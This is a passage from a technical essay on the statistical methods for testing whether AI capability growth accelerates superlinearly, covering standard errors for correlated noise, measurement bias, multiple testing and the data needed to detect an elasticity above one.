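Both versions assume that the starting level is accurate, and the false negative relationship returns if it isn't. *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* describes the same bias in a regression of final density on initial density, where measurement error exaggerates the estimated effect of crowding on survival.

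Roodman objects to how Kremer's method treats random shocks to growth. A shock changes the level, which changes all later growth. As a result, if the regression's assumed error distribution is correct for five-year steps, it is wrong for ten-year steps. This matters for AI because release dates are unevenly spaced.

Roodman instead models growth in continuous time, with a random shock at every instant, and derives the distribution of outcomes over an interval of any length. The method gives p = 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, for gross world product since 10,000 BCE. This precision depends on one equation holding for 12,000 years, which is doubtful. When Roodman refitted the model to earlier data only, actual world product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its forecasts.

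Erdil and colleagues add sudden jumps to this kind of model, partly because the chess program Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Leaving out jumps can bias the exponents, but the estimates also depend substantially on how the jumps and other noise enter the equation. These methods work best with abundant data, and a handful of AI releases is not enough to determine which version of the equation is right.

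### State-space models and instrumental variables

A state-space model separates unobserved true capability from the measured score. One equation describes how true capability changes, and another how measurements scatter around it. Jafari and colleagues suggest modeling log capability as following a gradually changing trend, estimating it with a Kalman smoother (a standard algorithm for this kind of model), and calculating slopes from the smoothed series.

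The tester has to assume or estimate how much of each unexpected change in the data is measurement error and how much is real progress. Too little smoothing leaves noise in the speeds, while too much turns the log of capability into a straight line. A straight line means exponential growth, so the estimate of p moves towards one whatever the true feedback. Fitting the slope after smoothing also treats the smoothed levels as exact.

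Estimating p inside the state-space model avoids this last problem. *Opposing effects of spatiotemporal variation in resources and temporal variation in climate* does this for seabird counts, combining an equation for how growth depends on population with one for counting errors. A version for AI would replace the population equation with the power law. It would still need enough data to distinguish noisy scores from uneven progress.

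Instrumental variables deal with measurement error without a full model of it. An instrument is a second variable that moves with true capability but not with the errors in the main index. Jafari and colleagues give the formula

p̂ = Cov(log speed, log Z) / Cov(log level, log Z)

where Z is the instrument and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two series vary together. An index built from a separate set of benchmarks could serve as Z. Its errors would not enter the main index's speeds, so the false relationship between level and speed would disappear on average.

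The assumption fails if both indices have the same errors. For example, if a company's training data contained questions from both sets of benchmarks, its model would score too high on both. An earlier level of the same index is another possible instrument, but errors from lucky records persist into later levels. Even a good instrument removes only the bias from measurement error. The speeds remain noisy, and if investment was rising, the result is still a path slope.

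## Standard errors for correlated noise in short series

However the tester calculates the slope, its uncertainty depends on the noise in the speeds. The ordinary standard error of a fitted slope comes from

SE² = s² / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the log midpoint for increment t, and s² is the sum of squared residuals (the vertical distances from the points to the line) divided by n − 2, where n is the number of increments. The formula assumes that the noise has the same typical size in every log speed and is uncorrelated from one to the next.

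AI series break both assumptions. The noise varies in size, because differencing magnifies errors most when capability has grown little over the interval. The noise is also correlated over time. If a chip shortage slows progress for a year and the tester measures quarterly, the four low speeds have a single cause, but the ordinary standard error treats them as four independent pieces of evidence and is therefore too small.

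### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same standard error as the correlated ones. If the correlation between neighbouring observations is ρ and fades geometrically at longer distances, it is roughly

n_eff = n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, 100 observations carry as much information as about 33 independent ones, and 30 carry as much as 10. With ρ = 0.8, 100 observations carry only as much as 11.

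For a slope, the relevant ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values of the product of the noise and the regressor. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, note that if the regressor and the noise are independent and each has a correlation that fades geometrically, this ρ is the product of their separate correlations between neighbouring values. The log of capability changes slowly, so its own correlation is close to one, and ρ is close to the correlation of the noise.

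When the noise is correlated, m in the earlier formula for the standard error of a local slope, σ/(τ·√m), therefore has to be the effective sample size. Jafari and colleagues call m the number of "effective samples" but don't define the term or explain how to calculate it. A tester who uses the raw count when ρ = 0.5 gets a standard error about 40% too small.

### The Newey–West formula

The most common remedy keeps the fitted slope and changes only its standard error. It comes from Newey and West (1987), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*. For each increment, let e_t be the residual and let

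z_t = (x_t − x̄)·e_t

This is the increment's contribution to the error in the slope, apart from a constant factor. Then add up the products of contributions that are j increments apart:

G_j = Σ z_t·z_(t−j)

The Newey–West standard error is

SE² = [G_0 + 2·Σ w_j·G_j] / [Σ (x_t − x̄)²]², with w_j = 1 − j/S

The outer sum runs over lags j = 1 to S − 1. G_0 allows the noise to vary in size between increments, because it uses each increment's own residual instead of an average. The other terms allow for correlation over time. Their weights decline linearly to zero at lag S, so S = 2 uses one lag with a weight of one half.

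The declining weights ensure that the estimated variance is never negative, whereas equal weights can make it negative. The tester still has to choose S. If S is too small, the formula misses correlation at longer distances, and if it is too large, the result depends on products that can barely be estimated from a short series. A common textbook rule is S = 0.75·n^(1/3), rounded up, which gives S = 2 for 5 increments and S = 5 for 200.

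### The misread series again

In the six-level example, the tester misread the third level as 1.84 instead of 1.75 and got a slope of 1.37. The next table shows the quantities used to calculate the slope's standard error.

| Levels | x − x̄ | Residual e | Contribution z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.30 | −0.653 | −0.026 | 0.0167 |
| 1.30 to 1.84 | −0.348 | 0.146 | −0.0506 |
| 1.84 to 2.45 | −0.031 | −0.165 | 0.0051 |
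| 2.45 to 3.60 | 0.305 | 0.010 | 0.0031 |
| 3.60 to 5.70 | 0.727 | 0.035 | 0.0257 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.0506, so s² is 0.0169. Dividing s² by 1.169, the sum of (x − x̄)², and taking the square root gives an ordinary standard error of 0.12.

For the Newey–West version with S = 2, G_0 is 0.00354 and G_1 is −0.00101, so the standard error is √(0.00354 − 0.00101)/1.169, or about 0.04. The correction is meant to prevent overconfidence, but here it cuts the standard error by almost two thirds.

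Most of the fall comes from allowing for uneven noise, since G_0 alone would give 0.05. The two large residuals are near the middle of the window, where they affect the slope less, and the residuals at the ends are small. But small residuals at the ends are poor evidence of small noise there, because least squares pulls the line towards the end points.

The negative G_1 accounts for the rest. Some negative correlation is real here, because differencing gives neighbouring speeds opposite errors, which partly cancel in the slope. But five increments are too few to estimate how much cancellation to expect. They form only four neighbouring pairs, and more than four fifths of G_1 comes from the first and second increments, whereas the pair that shares the misread level is the second and third.

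If all six levels have independent percentage errors of the same typical size, errors of about 2.5% would produce this much scatter on average, and the slope's true standard error would be about 0.08. Under this assumption, the ordinary standard error is too large by about half, and the Newey–West standard error is too small by almost half. The Newey–West standard error is more misleading in a test for superlinear feedback, because a standard error that is too small causes false positives.

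If the tester overstates the first level instead, the estimated slope is 1.52, which is further from the correct value, yet the ordinary standard error falls to 0.08 and the Newey–West standard error is 0.06. The ordinary standard error falls because the overstated point pulls the fitted line towards itself, leaving less scatter around the line.

### How often the tests raise false alarms

Lazarus and colleagues simulated regressions with 200 observations, in which both the regressor and the noise were correlated over time, and counted how often a nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis. The three columns on the right use different values of the ρ that determines effective sample size.

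| Method | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newey–West, textbook S, normal critical values | 8.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Newey–West, longer lags, adjusted critical values | 6.7% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Cosine test | 6.2% | 7.1% | 9.7% |

For the elasticity, Jafari and colleagues prescribe a Newey–West standard error with critical values from the normal distribution, which is close to the first row. They don't give a rule for choosing S.

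Results are worse in shorter series. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) simulates studies that look for a sudden change in a trending series, such as disease rates before and after a vaccination programme. In the simulations with 20 or 50 observations, 95% confidence intervals based on Newey–West errors contained the true value only 74.3% of the time, so the corresponding tests would reject a true null about 26% of the time. Intervals based on ordinary standard errors did better, at 84.3%, even though the noise was positively correlated in every scenario.

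Bottomley and colleagues give two reasons for the low coverage. Fitting the model to the data makes the residuals vary less than the true errors, so the estimated standard error is too small on average. The estimated standard error also varies from sample to sample, and normal critical values don't account for that variation. Adding parameters to describe the correlation makes both problems worse. In the short series, the lowest coverage (65.2%) came from the correct model of the noise, which has three correlation parameters.

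*Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) tested 800 combinations of series length, correlation and effect size, with between 6 and 100 observations. In short series, one-lag Newey–West standard errors understated the true uncertainty by more than ordinary standard errors did. With fewer than 24 observations, estimates of the correlation were often negative even though the true correlation was zero or positive. A negative G_1 in a short AI series is therefore weak evidence that the errors cancel.

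A tester also cannot find out beforehand whether a correction is necessary. The Durbin–Watson test, a standard check for correlated residuals, never detected correlation in Turner and colleagues' series of fewer than 12 observations. With 48 observations and a true correlation of 0.2, the test detected it 7% of the time.

### Longer lags and larger critical values

Using more lags captures more of the correlation, but it can also shrink the estimated standard error. Least squares makes the contributions z_t sum to zero, so the estimated variance would be exactly zero if every lag had full weight. In the misread example, raising S from 2 to 5 lowers the Newey–West standard error from 0.043 to 0.029.

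Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) deal with this by adjusting the critical values. Traditional theory assumes that S becomes negligible compared with the sample size n, so the estimated standard error converges and the normal distribution applies. Their fixed-b approach instead holds the ratio b = S/n fixed. The standard error then stays random however long the series gets, and the critical values increase to allow for its randomness and downward bias. When S equals the whole sample, the critical value for a one-sided 5% test is about 3.8 instead of 1.645.

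In Kiefer and Vogelsang's simulations, a larger S brings the false alarm rate closer to the stated level but makes the test less likely to detect a real effect. Lazarus and colleagues put most of the weight on avoiding false alarms and recommend S = 1.3·√n with fixed-b critical values.

They also recommend a cosine test, which multiplies the contributions z_t by several slow cosine waves, sums each set of products, and averages the squares of those sums. The slow waves pick up slow noise, which ordinary standard errors miss. The number of waves is 0.4·n^(2/3), rounded down, and the critical values come from Student's t distribution with that many degrees of freedom.

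| Observations | Textbook S | Recommended S | Cosine waves | One-sided 5% critical value, cosine test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6.31 |
| 30 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 1.86 |

With ten observations, the cosine test estimates the noise from a single number, which is why its critical value is as high as 6.31. The same is true with the five increments in the misread example. The cosine standard error there is 0.05, close to the Newey–West one, but multiplying it by 6.31 gives a margin of error of about 0.31, compared with 0.07 for Newey–West with a normal critical value.

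Calculating the residuals with the slope fixed at its value under the null hypothesis, which here is one, also reduces false alarms. In the simulations by Lazarus and colleagues, this lowered the cosine test's rejection rates to between 5.2% and 6.3%. But it can also make the test much less likely to detect a real effect.

None of these methods is guaranteed to work in general. Preinerstorfer and Pötscher (2013) proved in *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* that, under some permitted pattern of correlation, tests of this type usually either reject a true null almost every time or almost never reject a false one. Their proposed adjustment solves the problem in many cases, but *Controlling the Size of Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2016) identifies others in which no critical value, however large, controls the false positive rate.

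### Prewhitening, bootstraps and models of the noise

Prewhitening removes most of the correlation before the Newey–West formula estimates the rest. The tester predicts each z_t from the one before, applies the formula to the prediction errors, and scales the result back up. Jafari and colleagues recommend it for noisy series. In simulations in *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021), prewhitening often brought the false alarm rate closer to the stated rate when the statistical properties of the series stayed constant over time. But it requires an estimate of the correlation, and estimates from short series tend to be too low. On the misread example, a simple version gives a standard error below 0.04, which is no improvement.

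Testers should also report their software settings, because "Newey–West errors" can refer to different formulas. According to R Documentation's *NeweyWest*, users of that function have to turn prewhitening off to get the 1987 estimator.

A block bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It cuts the series into blocks of neighbouring observations and resamples them, which keeps the correlation within each block. Ten observations yield only about three blocks of three or four. Kiefer and Vogelsang found that fixed-b critical values perform about as well as the bootstrap, so simulation alone doesn't overcome a lack of data.

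A parametric bootstrap is more promising for AI series. The tester simulates capability with an elasticity of one, adds measurement errors to the levels, calculates speeds and slopes as for the real data, and records how often the simulated slope is at least as high as the real one. The simulated speeds have the negative correlation that differencing creates, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it from a handful of residuals. The result is reliable only if the assumed size and pattern of the errors are realistic. Repeated runs of the same benchmark could help estimate the size of the measurement errors, but not how much research progress itself varies.

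The Prais–Winsten method models the noise with a single correlation and transforms the data to remove it. Its intervals had the best coverage in Bottomley and colleagues' short series, at 88.0%. But the transformation mixes each observation with the previous one. This can bias the slope in AI data, where a lucky year raises all later levels of capability and so makes the regressor depend on past noise. Lazarus and colleagues give this kind of bias as the reason many economists keep the ordinary slope and correct only the standard error.

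### What 10, 30 or 100 observations allow

With about ten observations, no method can reliably estimate the correlation from the data. Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary standard errors for series of up to about 12 points, because corrections for correlation do more harm than good. Ordinary errors are still inaccurate for such short series, but they are the least bad choice. A parametric bootstrap with several plausible noise patterns would at least show how much the answer depends on the assumed pattern.

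The cosine test has a usable critical value at around 30 observations. Turner and colleagues also got close to 95% coverage with 24 or more observations by combining restricted maximum likelihood, which reduces the bias in the estimated noise, with an adjustment to the degrees of freedom. This worked for correlations of up to 0.6, but it models the noise similarly to Prais–Winsten and so has the same drawback for AI data.

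The choice of method still matters a great deal at this length. Turner and colleagues reanalysed 34 monthly infection rates from a hospital that had started cleaning rooms with bleach. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the cleaning had no immediate effect, was 0.002 with one-lag Newey–West errors and 0.095 with adjusted restricted maximum likelihood. METR's time horizon data cover 26 AI systems, so they would provide at most 25 increments, and fewer if only record scores count.

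With 100 observations, longer lags and fixed-b critical values work reasonably well if the correlation is moderate. Lazarus and colleagues designed their rules for a ρ of up to 0.7, not for highly persistent regressors such as a steadily rising log of capability. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* warns that even 100 time points can be a small sample when correlation is strong. In Bottomley and colleagues' 155 months of data on childhood pneumonia in Kenya, every method gave an estimated reduction of about 27% after vaccination, but the Newey–West interval ran from 6% to 43% and the Prais–Winsten interval included zero.

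### Trends and spurious regression

HAC methods assume that correlation fades as observations get further apart. It doesn't fade in a random walk, a series in which every shock permanently changes the level. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold repeatedly regressed one random walk on another, unrelated one, with 50 observations of each. Using the usual 5% test, they found a significant relationship about three quarters of the time. They called such results spurious regressions. The problem gets worse with longer series, because the apparent significance grows.

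Log speed and log capability both rise over time, but that alone doesn't make their relationship spurious, because capability is the accumulated sum of past speeds. The problem arises if the difference between them, which is the log of the growth rate, drifts for reasons unrelated to the level of capability, such as permanent changes in management or investors' moods. If the growth rate happens to drift upwards during the window, the fitted slope will be above one even without superlinear feedback.

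If the log growth rate is a random walk and the log of capability rises at a nearly steady pace, the slope's true standard error is roughly 1.2·√n times the ordinary one. With 30 observations, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of almost seven, so a one-sided 5% test that uses it gives a false positive about 40% of the time. A Newey–West standard error with a few lags corrects only a small part of this bias.

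The standard remedy is to regress the change in log speed from one interval to the next on the change in log capability, because differencing turns a random walk into independent shocks. But when growth is fairly steady, log capability changes by similar amounts in every interval, which leaves little variation to estimate a slope from. The extra differencing also magnifies measurement error further.

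### Bias and repeated information

A standard error describes how far estimates scatter around their own average, which may not be the true elasticity. In the earlier example, more enthusiastic investors raised the path slope to 1.37 without any AI feedback, and a smaller standard error would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The same is true of the bias from using a level measured with error on both sides of the regression.

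Interpolation also creates false precision. Suppose the tester turns the five half-yearly increments of the misread series into 30 monthly ones by entering each speed and midpoint six times. The slope stays at 1.37 and there are still only five measured increments, but the ordinary standard error falls from 0.12 to 0.04. The Newey–West standard error with the textbook S of 3 also falls, to 0.03.

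Overlapping observations have a similar effect. Five years of monthly data contain 49 twelve-month changes, but only five that don't overlap. Neighbouring changes share eleven of their twelve months, so the errors are correlated at lags of up to eleven months. The textbook rule for 49 observations gives S = 3, which covers only the first two.

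## Testing whether the elasticity exceeds one

Once the tester has a slope, p̂, and a standard error that allows for correlated noise, the test is a single comparison. The null hypothesis is that p is at most one, and the tester rejects it if

p̂ − c·SE > 1

Here c is the critical value, which for a 5% test is 1.645 if the standard error is reliable, and larger in short series. In the six-level example with the misread third level, the slope is 1.37 and the ordinary standard error is 0.12. With five increments, c is 2.35 (from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), so the left-hand side is 1.09 and the tester rejects the null.

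The test is one-sided because only an elasticity above one would mean superlinear feedback. A two-sided test would also check for an elasticity below one, so it splits the 5% false alarm rate between the two directions. With a standard error of 0.2, the estimate would then have to reach 1.39 instead of 1.33 before we could conclude that p is above one. The tester has to choose the direction before seeing the estimate, because testing on whichever side of one the estimate falls raises the false alarm rate to 10%.

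The null hypothesis is that the elasticity p is at most one, but the test's false positive rate is 5% only when p is exactly one. If p is 0.8 and the standard error is 0.2, the rate is about 0.4%.

### What a rejection supports

Rejecting the hypothesis that the elasticity is at most one is evidence that the speed of improvement rose more than in proportion to capability, on the chosen scale and over the dates in the window. It is evidence of superlinear research feedback only if the tester has also accounted for rising investment; otherwise it is evidence only about the path slope.

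Rejecting the null also doesn't show that the acceleration will last. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as one where the growth rate keeps rising at a sustained proportional rate in the long run, which excludes a rise that is temporary or levels off. Ord considers it plausible that rounds of improvement will get shorter until they reach a minimum length, after which growth will be exponential. In that case, a test run while the rounds were still getting shorter could correctly reject the null, even though the growth rate would later stop rising.

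Jafari and colleagues go further and convert a sustained slope above 1 + δ into a latest possible date for blow-up. The date holds only if the elasticity stays above 1 + δ at all higher levels of capability, which no historical data can establish. The date is also imprecise. If capability is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, an elasticity estimate of 1.4 implies blow-up within 2.5 years. With a standard error of 0.2, a one-sided 5% test would not reject an elasticity as low as 1.07, which implies blow-up within 14 years.

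### Whether failure to reject certifies safety

Jafari and colleagues also consider the case where the test does not reject the null over a long period. If the speed of improvement also stays below a physical ceiling, Φ(I)·φ(t), that meets the Osgood condition, they say the combination "certifies nonsingularity", meaning that capability cannot become infinite in finite time.

The test adds nothing to the certificate. According to the paper's theorem, a ceiling that holds at every level of capability is enough to rule out blow-up, whatever the elasticity. On the I·log I path, for example, a tester with enough data would reject the null even though capability never blows up. Without a ceiling, failing to reject the null does not rule out blow-up.

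Failure to reject may only mean that the data are weak. If the true elasticity is 1.39, a 5% test fails to reject about 1% of the time when the standard error is 0.1, 38% when it is 0.2, and 81% when it is 0.5. Jafari and colleagues describe their tests as conservative, so that they "fail safe under ambiguity". But if failure to reject counts as evidence of safety, noisier data make a finding of safety more likely.

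Medical researchers know this problem well. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a trial with fewer participants is more likely to find no significant difference between two treatments, even though removing participants does not make the treatments more alike. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) tells biologists that, in general, a conventional p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

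Jafari and colleagues make a related mistake in another of their proposed tests, which checks whether compute can grow faster relative to capital than bandwidth and power allow. They state that failure to reject the null implies a bound on the total elasticity "with probability at least 1 − α", where α is the significance level. But 1 − α is the minimum probability that the test doesn't reject the null if the null is true, not the probability that the null is true if the test doesn't reject it.

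The ceiling is also hard to establish from data. The paper suggests dividing the speed of improvement by the processing the hardware can supply, regressing the result on capability to estimate Φ, and checking whether the fitted Φ meets the Osgood condition. But a regression curve runs through the middle of the data, so many observations will lie above the supposed ceiling. The Osgood condition also depends on Φ at capability levels far beyond the data. Over a tenfold range of capability, a curve proportional to I can stay within about 12% of one proportional to I^1.1, but only the second allows blow-up.

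### Testing for safety

To find evidence that feedback is sublinear, a tester has to make the dangerous case the null hypothesis. The null is then that p is at least one, and the tester rejects it if

p̂ + c·SE < 1

The 5% significance level now limits the risk of declaring feedback sublinear when it is not, and noisy data make that conclusion harder to reach.

US water regulators already use a reversed null of this kind. The traditional null hypothesis is that wastewater is not toxic, according to *Module 6* (2024), a training text from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the agency's newer Test of Significant Toxicity, a laboratory shows that wastewater is not toxic by rejecting the hypothesis that it is, as EPA's *Comparison of Statistical Approaches Applied to the Ceriodaphnia dubia Chronic Toxicity Method* explains.

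Moore and Moore (2013) object that presuming toxicity increases the risk of false failures, particularly when the test organisms vary a lot. A reversed test for AI would have the same drawback. If the true elasticity is 0.8 and the standard error is 0.2, the tester will fail to show that feedback is sublinear about 74% of the time.

A confidence interval shows the results of both tests at once. Under the rule in *Null regions*, a result is significant only if the whole interval lies outside the range of values in the null hypothesis. For a pair of one-sided 5% tests, the matching interval is the 90% interval, p̂ ± 1.645·SE.

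| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.15 | 1.15 to 1.65 | Superlinear |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.85 | Sublinear |
| 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.61 to 1.59 | Neither |
| 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 to 1.09 | Neither, but any acceleration is weak |

The interval from 0.61 to 1.59 does not show whether the elasticity exceeds one. Each doubling of capability takes 31% longer than the last at the lower end and 34% less time at the upper end. The interval from 0.95 to 1.09 also includes one, but it is much more informative because even at its upper end, each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last.

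*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, 2025) gives a medical example of a wide interval. Researchers studying the blood thinner rivaroxaban reported "no increase" in the most serious kinds of bleeding among one group of patients. The estimated bleeding rate was 0.86 times the rate without the drug, but the 95% interval ran from 0.40 to 1.87, so the data were compatible with an 87% increase.

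Schmidt recommends deciding in advance how large a harmful effect would be acceptable, then testing whether the data exclude anything larger. This also helps with elasticities close to one, because if p is exactly one, no amount of data will show that it is below one. A tester who can tolerate slow acceleration could instead make the null p ≥ 1.1, and the estimate of 1.02 in the table would then pass the test.

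Rising investment is less of a problem for the reversed test. It pushes the path slope above the feedback elasticity, so a path slope clearly below one is evidence of sublinear feedback even if the tester has not separated out investment. A badly chosen capability scale could still distort the result.

Even a convincing result applies only to the levels of capability in the data. Suppose capability, I, improves at a speed of √I up to a level of 100, and I^1.5/100 above it. Starting from a level of 1, capability takes 18 units of time to reach 100. The elasticity is 0.5 during that time, so a tester with perfect data would correctly find that feedback is sublinear. Above 100 the elasticity is 1.5, and capability becomes infinite 20 units of time after passing that level.

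### Repeated tests and false alarms

Jafari and colleagues repeat the test as the window of dates moves forward. Each test has a 5% false alarm rate, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. If p is exactly one throughout, that chance is 40% for ten independent tests and 64% for twenty.

Overlapping windows give similar slopes only if the window moves a short distance, so repeating the test adds little risk only in that case. With steady growth and independent noise in the speeds, the old and new slopes have a correlation of 0.70 when the window moves by a tenth of its length, 0.42 when it moves by a fifth, and −0.25 when it moves by half.

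The correlation turns negative because a run of speeds that are high by chance in the shared half comes late in the earlier window, where it raises the slope, and early in the later window, where it lowers the slope. Three windows, each starting half a window after the last, therefore have at least a 14% chance of producing a false alarm, which is no better than three independent tests.

The paper's rule for records with sudden breaks makes this worse. It allows a claim of singularity if the estimated elasticity is above one in any single period between breaks when no physical ceiling was limiting progress. As written, the rule does not require the estimate to be significantly above one. If the true elasticity is exactly one in each of four such periods, at least one estimate has a 94% chance of being above one. The paper leaves sequential tests, which are designed for repeated use, to future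 work.

If the tester knows how many tests there will be, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among them. Ten tests at 0.5% each have a combined false alarm rate of at most 5%, whether or not their windows overlap. The critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.58, so with a standard error of 0.2 the estimate has to exceed 1.52 instead of 1.33.

If monitoring has no planned end, the tester can use a smaller share of the 5% for each test. With one test a year, the level could start at 2.5% and halve each year, to 1.25% in the second and 0.625% in the third. The levels never add up to more than 5%, but the critical value rises each year, from 1.96 to 2.24 to 2.50 in the first three.

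Another approach uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if p is, say, 1.39, divided by their probability if p is one. The tester updates the ratio with each new observation and concludes that p exceeds one if the ratio reaches 20. If p is one, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

The reason is that, when p is one, the ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler's average wealth stays at one dollar, so at most one gambler in 20 can ever reach 20 dollars. The guarantee requires a correct model of the noise, including its correlation over time, and a short AI data series may not be enough to build one.

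Schmidt is sceptical of routine corrections for multiple tests, because they make real effects harder to detect and cannot distinguish true positives from false ones. He gives more weight to replication and consistency. For AI, this could mean repeating the test with different benchmarks or another company's data. But a company or regulator that plans to act on the first alarm still needs to control the false alarm rate. Acting only after a second rejection, in a window that shares no data with the first, would combine replication with false alarm control, but it would mean waiting for a whole new window.

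### How much data the test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it rejects the null when the null is false. Before collecting data, a tester can calculate how many effective observations would give the desired power:

m ≈ (z₁ + z₂)²·σ² / (δ²·τ²)

Here δ is p − 1, σ is the typical size of the residuals in log speed, and τ is the standard deviation of log capability. For a 5% test with 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. If the true elasticity were 1.645 standard errors above one, the estimate would exceed the test's threshold half the time. Another 0.842 standard errors raises that to 80%, so δ must equal 2.487 standard errors. Substituting the earlier approximation for the standard error, σ/(τ·√m), gives the formula.

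Suppose σ is 0.3 and τ is 0.6. Under steady growth, a τ of 0.6 corresponds to capability rising about eightfold during the window.

| True elasticity | Standard error required | Effective observations | Raw observations if ρ = 0.5 | Observations by the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.157 | 10 | 30 | 89 |
| 1.2 | 0.080 | 39 | 116 | 261 |
| 1.1 | 0.040 | 155 | 464 | 903 |

The last column comes from Jafari and colleagues' version, which mistakenly defines σ² as the variance of log speed itself. Log speed varies partly because capability rises, and the tester uses that variation to estimate the slope. Only the variation around the fitted line is noise. With p = 1.39, the total variance of log speed is 1.39² × 0.6² + 0.3², or about 0.79, whereas the variance of the residuals is 0.09.

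The published formula therefore gives almost nine times as many observations as needed in this case. It would give about 79 even if the data had no noise, although three accurate capability levels would then be enough to calculate the slope.

The corrected formula slightly understates the number of observations needed in small samples, because it uses critical values from the normal distribution. Using Student's t distribution instead raises the requirement for p = 1.39 from 10 observations to about 12. Uncertainty about the residual spread, σ, matters more, because doubling σ quadruples the number of observations needed.

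Lengthening the record raises both m and τ. If growth is roughly steady and the tester measures at the same intervals, m·τ² grows with the cube of the record's length. Detecting an elasticity of 1.1 rather than 1.39 then takes a record only about 2.5 times as long, with about 25 effective observations instead of 155. But capability would have to rise about 170-fold over that record, and the elasticity would have to stay constant throughout.

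Power calculations are for planning a test. Schmidt shows that once a test has failed to reject, calculating the power it would have had if the estimated elasticity were the true one ("post-hoc power") adds no information to the p-value. In one pair of medical examples, both results have a p-value of 0.71 and a post-hoc power of 7%, but one confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 1.91 and the other from 0.99 to 1.01. We learn almost nothing about the effect from the first interval, while the second all but rules out an effect of any practical importance.

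### The cube-root law for an ideal observer

How quickly could anyone detect acceleration under ideal conditions? Li and colleagues answer this for a model in which progress comes as separate ideas. Each idea multiplies algorithmic efficiency by the same factor, 1 + h, and the waiting time for the next idea is random. If the elasticity is above one, each idea also raises the average rate at which further ideas arrive, by a factor of e^ℓ, where

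ℓ = (p − 1)·log(1 + h)

The observer records the waiting times for the first n ideas and then decides once between two possibilities: ideas arrive at a constant average rate, or the rate has been rising by the factor e^ℓ with each idea since the start of the record. To keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss both at or below 5%, the observer needs about

n ≈ (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3) ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

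After k ideas, the log of the arrival rate differs between the two possibilities by k·ℓ, and the next waiting time provides evidence in proportion to the square of that difference. Over n ideas, the evidence adds up to a total proportional to ℓ²·n³. A reliable decision requires a fixed amount of evidence, so the number of ideas needed is proportional to the cube root of 1/ℓ². This is the cube-root law. In the regression, evidence also grows with the cube of the record's length.

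The next table gives the results for p = 1.39 and an initial growth rate that would double efficiency every 4.5 months. The time left is the time until efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decision | Rise in growth rate by then | Average time left (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7-fold | 10.1 months (9.4–10.8) |
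| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3-fold | 5.6 months (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11-fold | 1.7 months (0.9–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89-fold | 0.3 months (0.1–0.6) |

If progress comes from many small ideas, the randomness in their timing averages out quickly, and the observer can decide before efficiency has quadrupled. If each idea doubles efficiency, the observer needs nine ideas to be confident, and by then efficiency has grown 512-fold and little time remains. The formula is accurate when ℓ is small. For ideas that each raise efficiency by 1%, it gives 129, close to the exact answer of 130. For doublings, it gives 7.6, while the exact answer is nine.

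Li and colleagues made the conditions as favourable as possible for detecting acceleration. Their observer sees every idea as it arrives, without measurement error, and knows both the initial rate and the exact size of the acceleration. In reality, people outside an AI company see published papers and model releases, which are a late and incomplete record of ideas. An observer who sees only a coarser version of the full record can't do better than the results in the table, although one with other information, such as access to internal experiments, might.

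An observer usually has to estimate the initial rate from the same data. Li and colleagues expect that doing so requires about 1.59 times as many ideas, but they have not proved it. With 1% ideas, the number required would rise from 130 to about 206, leaving about 7.5 months instead of 10. The regression formula gives the same factor because it also estimates the baseline from the data.

The 5% error rates apply to a single decision after a fixed number of ideas. Li and colleagues warn against reusing them for a test repeated after every new idea, and list the best design for a continuous alarm as an open problem. The alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20 would control false alarms in their model but might not be the quickest.

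### Arbitrarily weak acceleration

The observer in this model looks for a known amount of acceleration. Li and colleagues prove that no fixed number of ideas is enough for a reliable test if the alternative is only that p is above one. As p approaches one, the waiting times under acceleration become almost indistinguishable from those under steady growth, so any test with a 5% false alarm rate detects sufficiently weak accelerations barely more than 5% of the time.

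With 130 ideas of 1% each, for example, a 5% test detects an elasticity of 1.39 about 95% of the time. It detects 1.039 only about 9% of the time, and 1.0039 about 5% of the time, which is barely above its false positive rate. The regression has the same limitation, because the required number of observations grows without bound as δ approaches zero.

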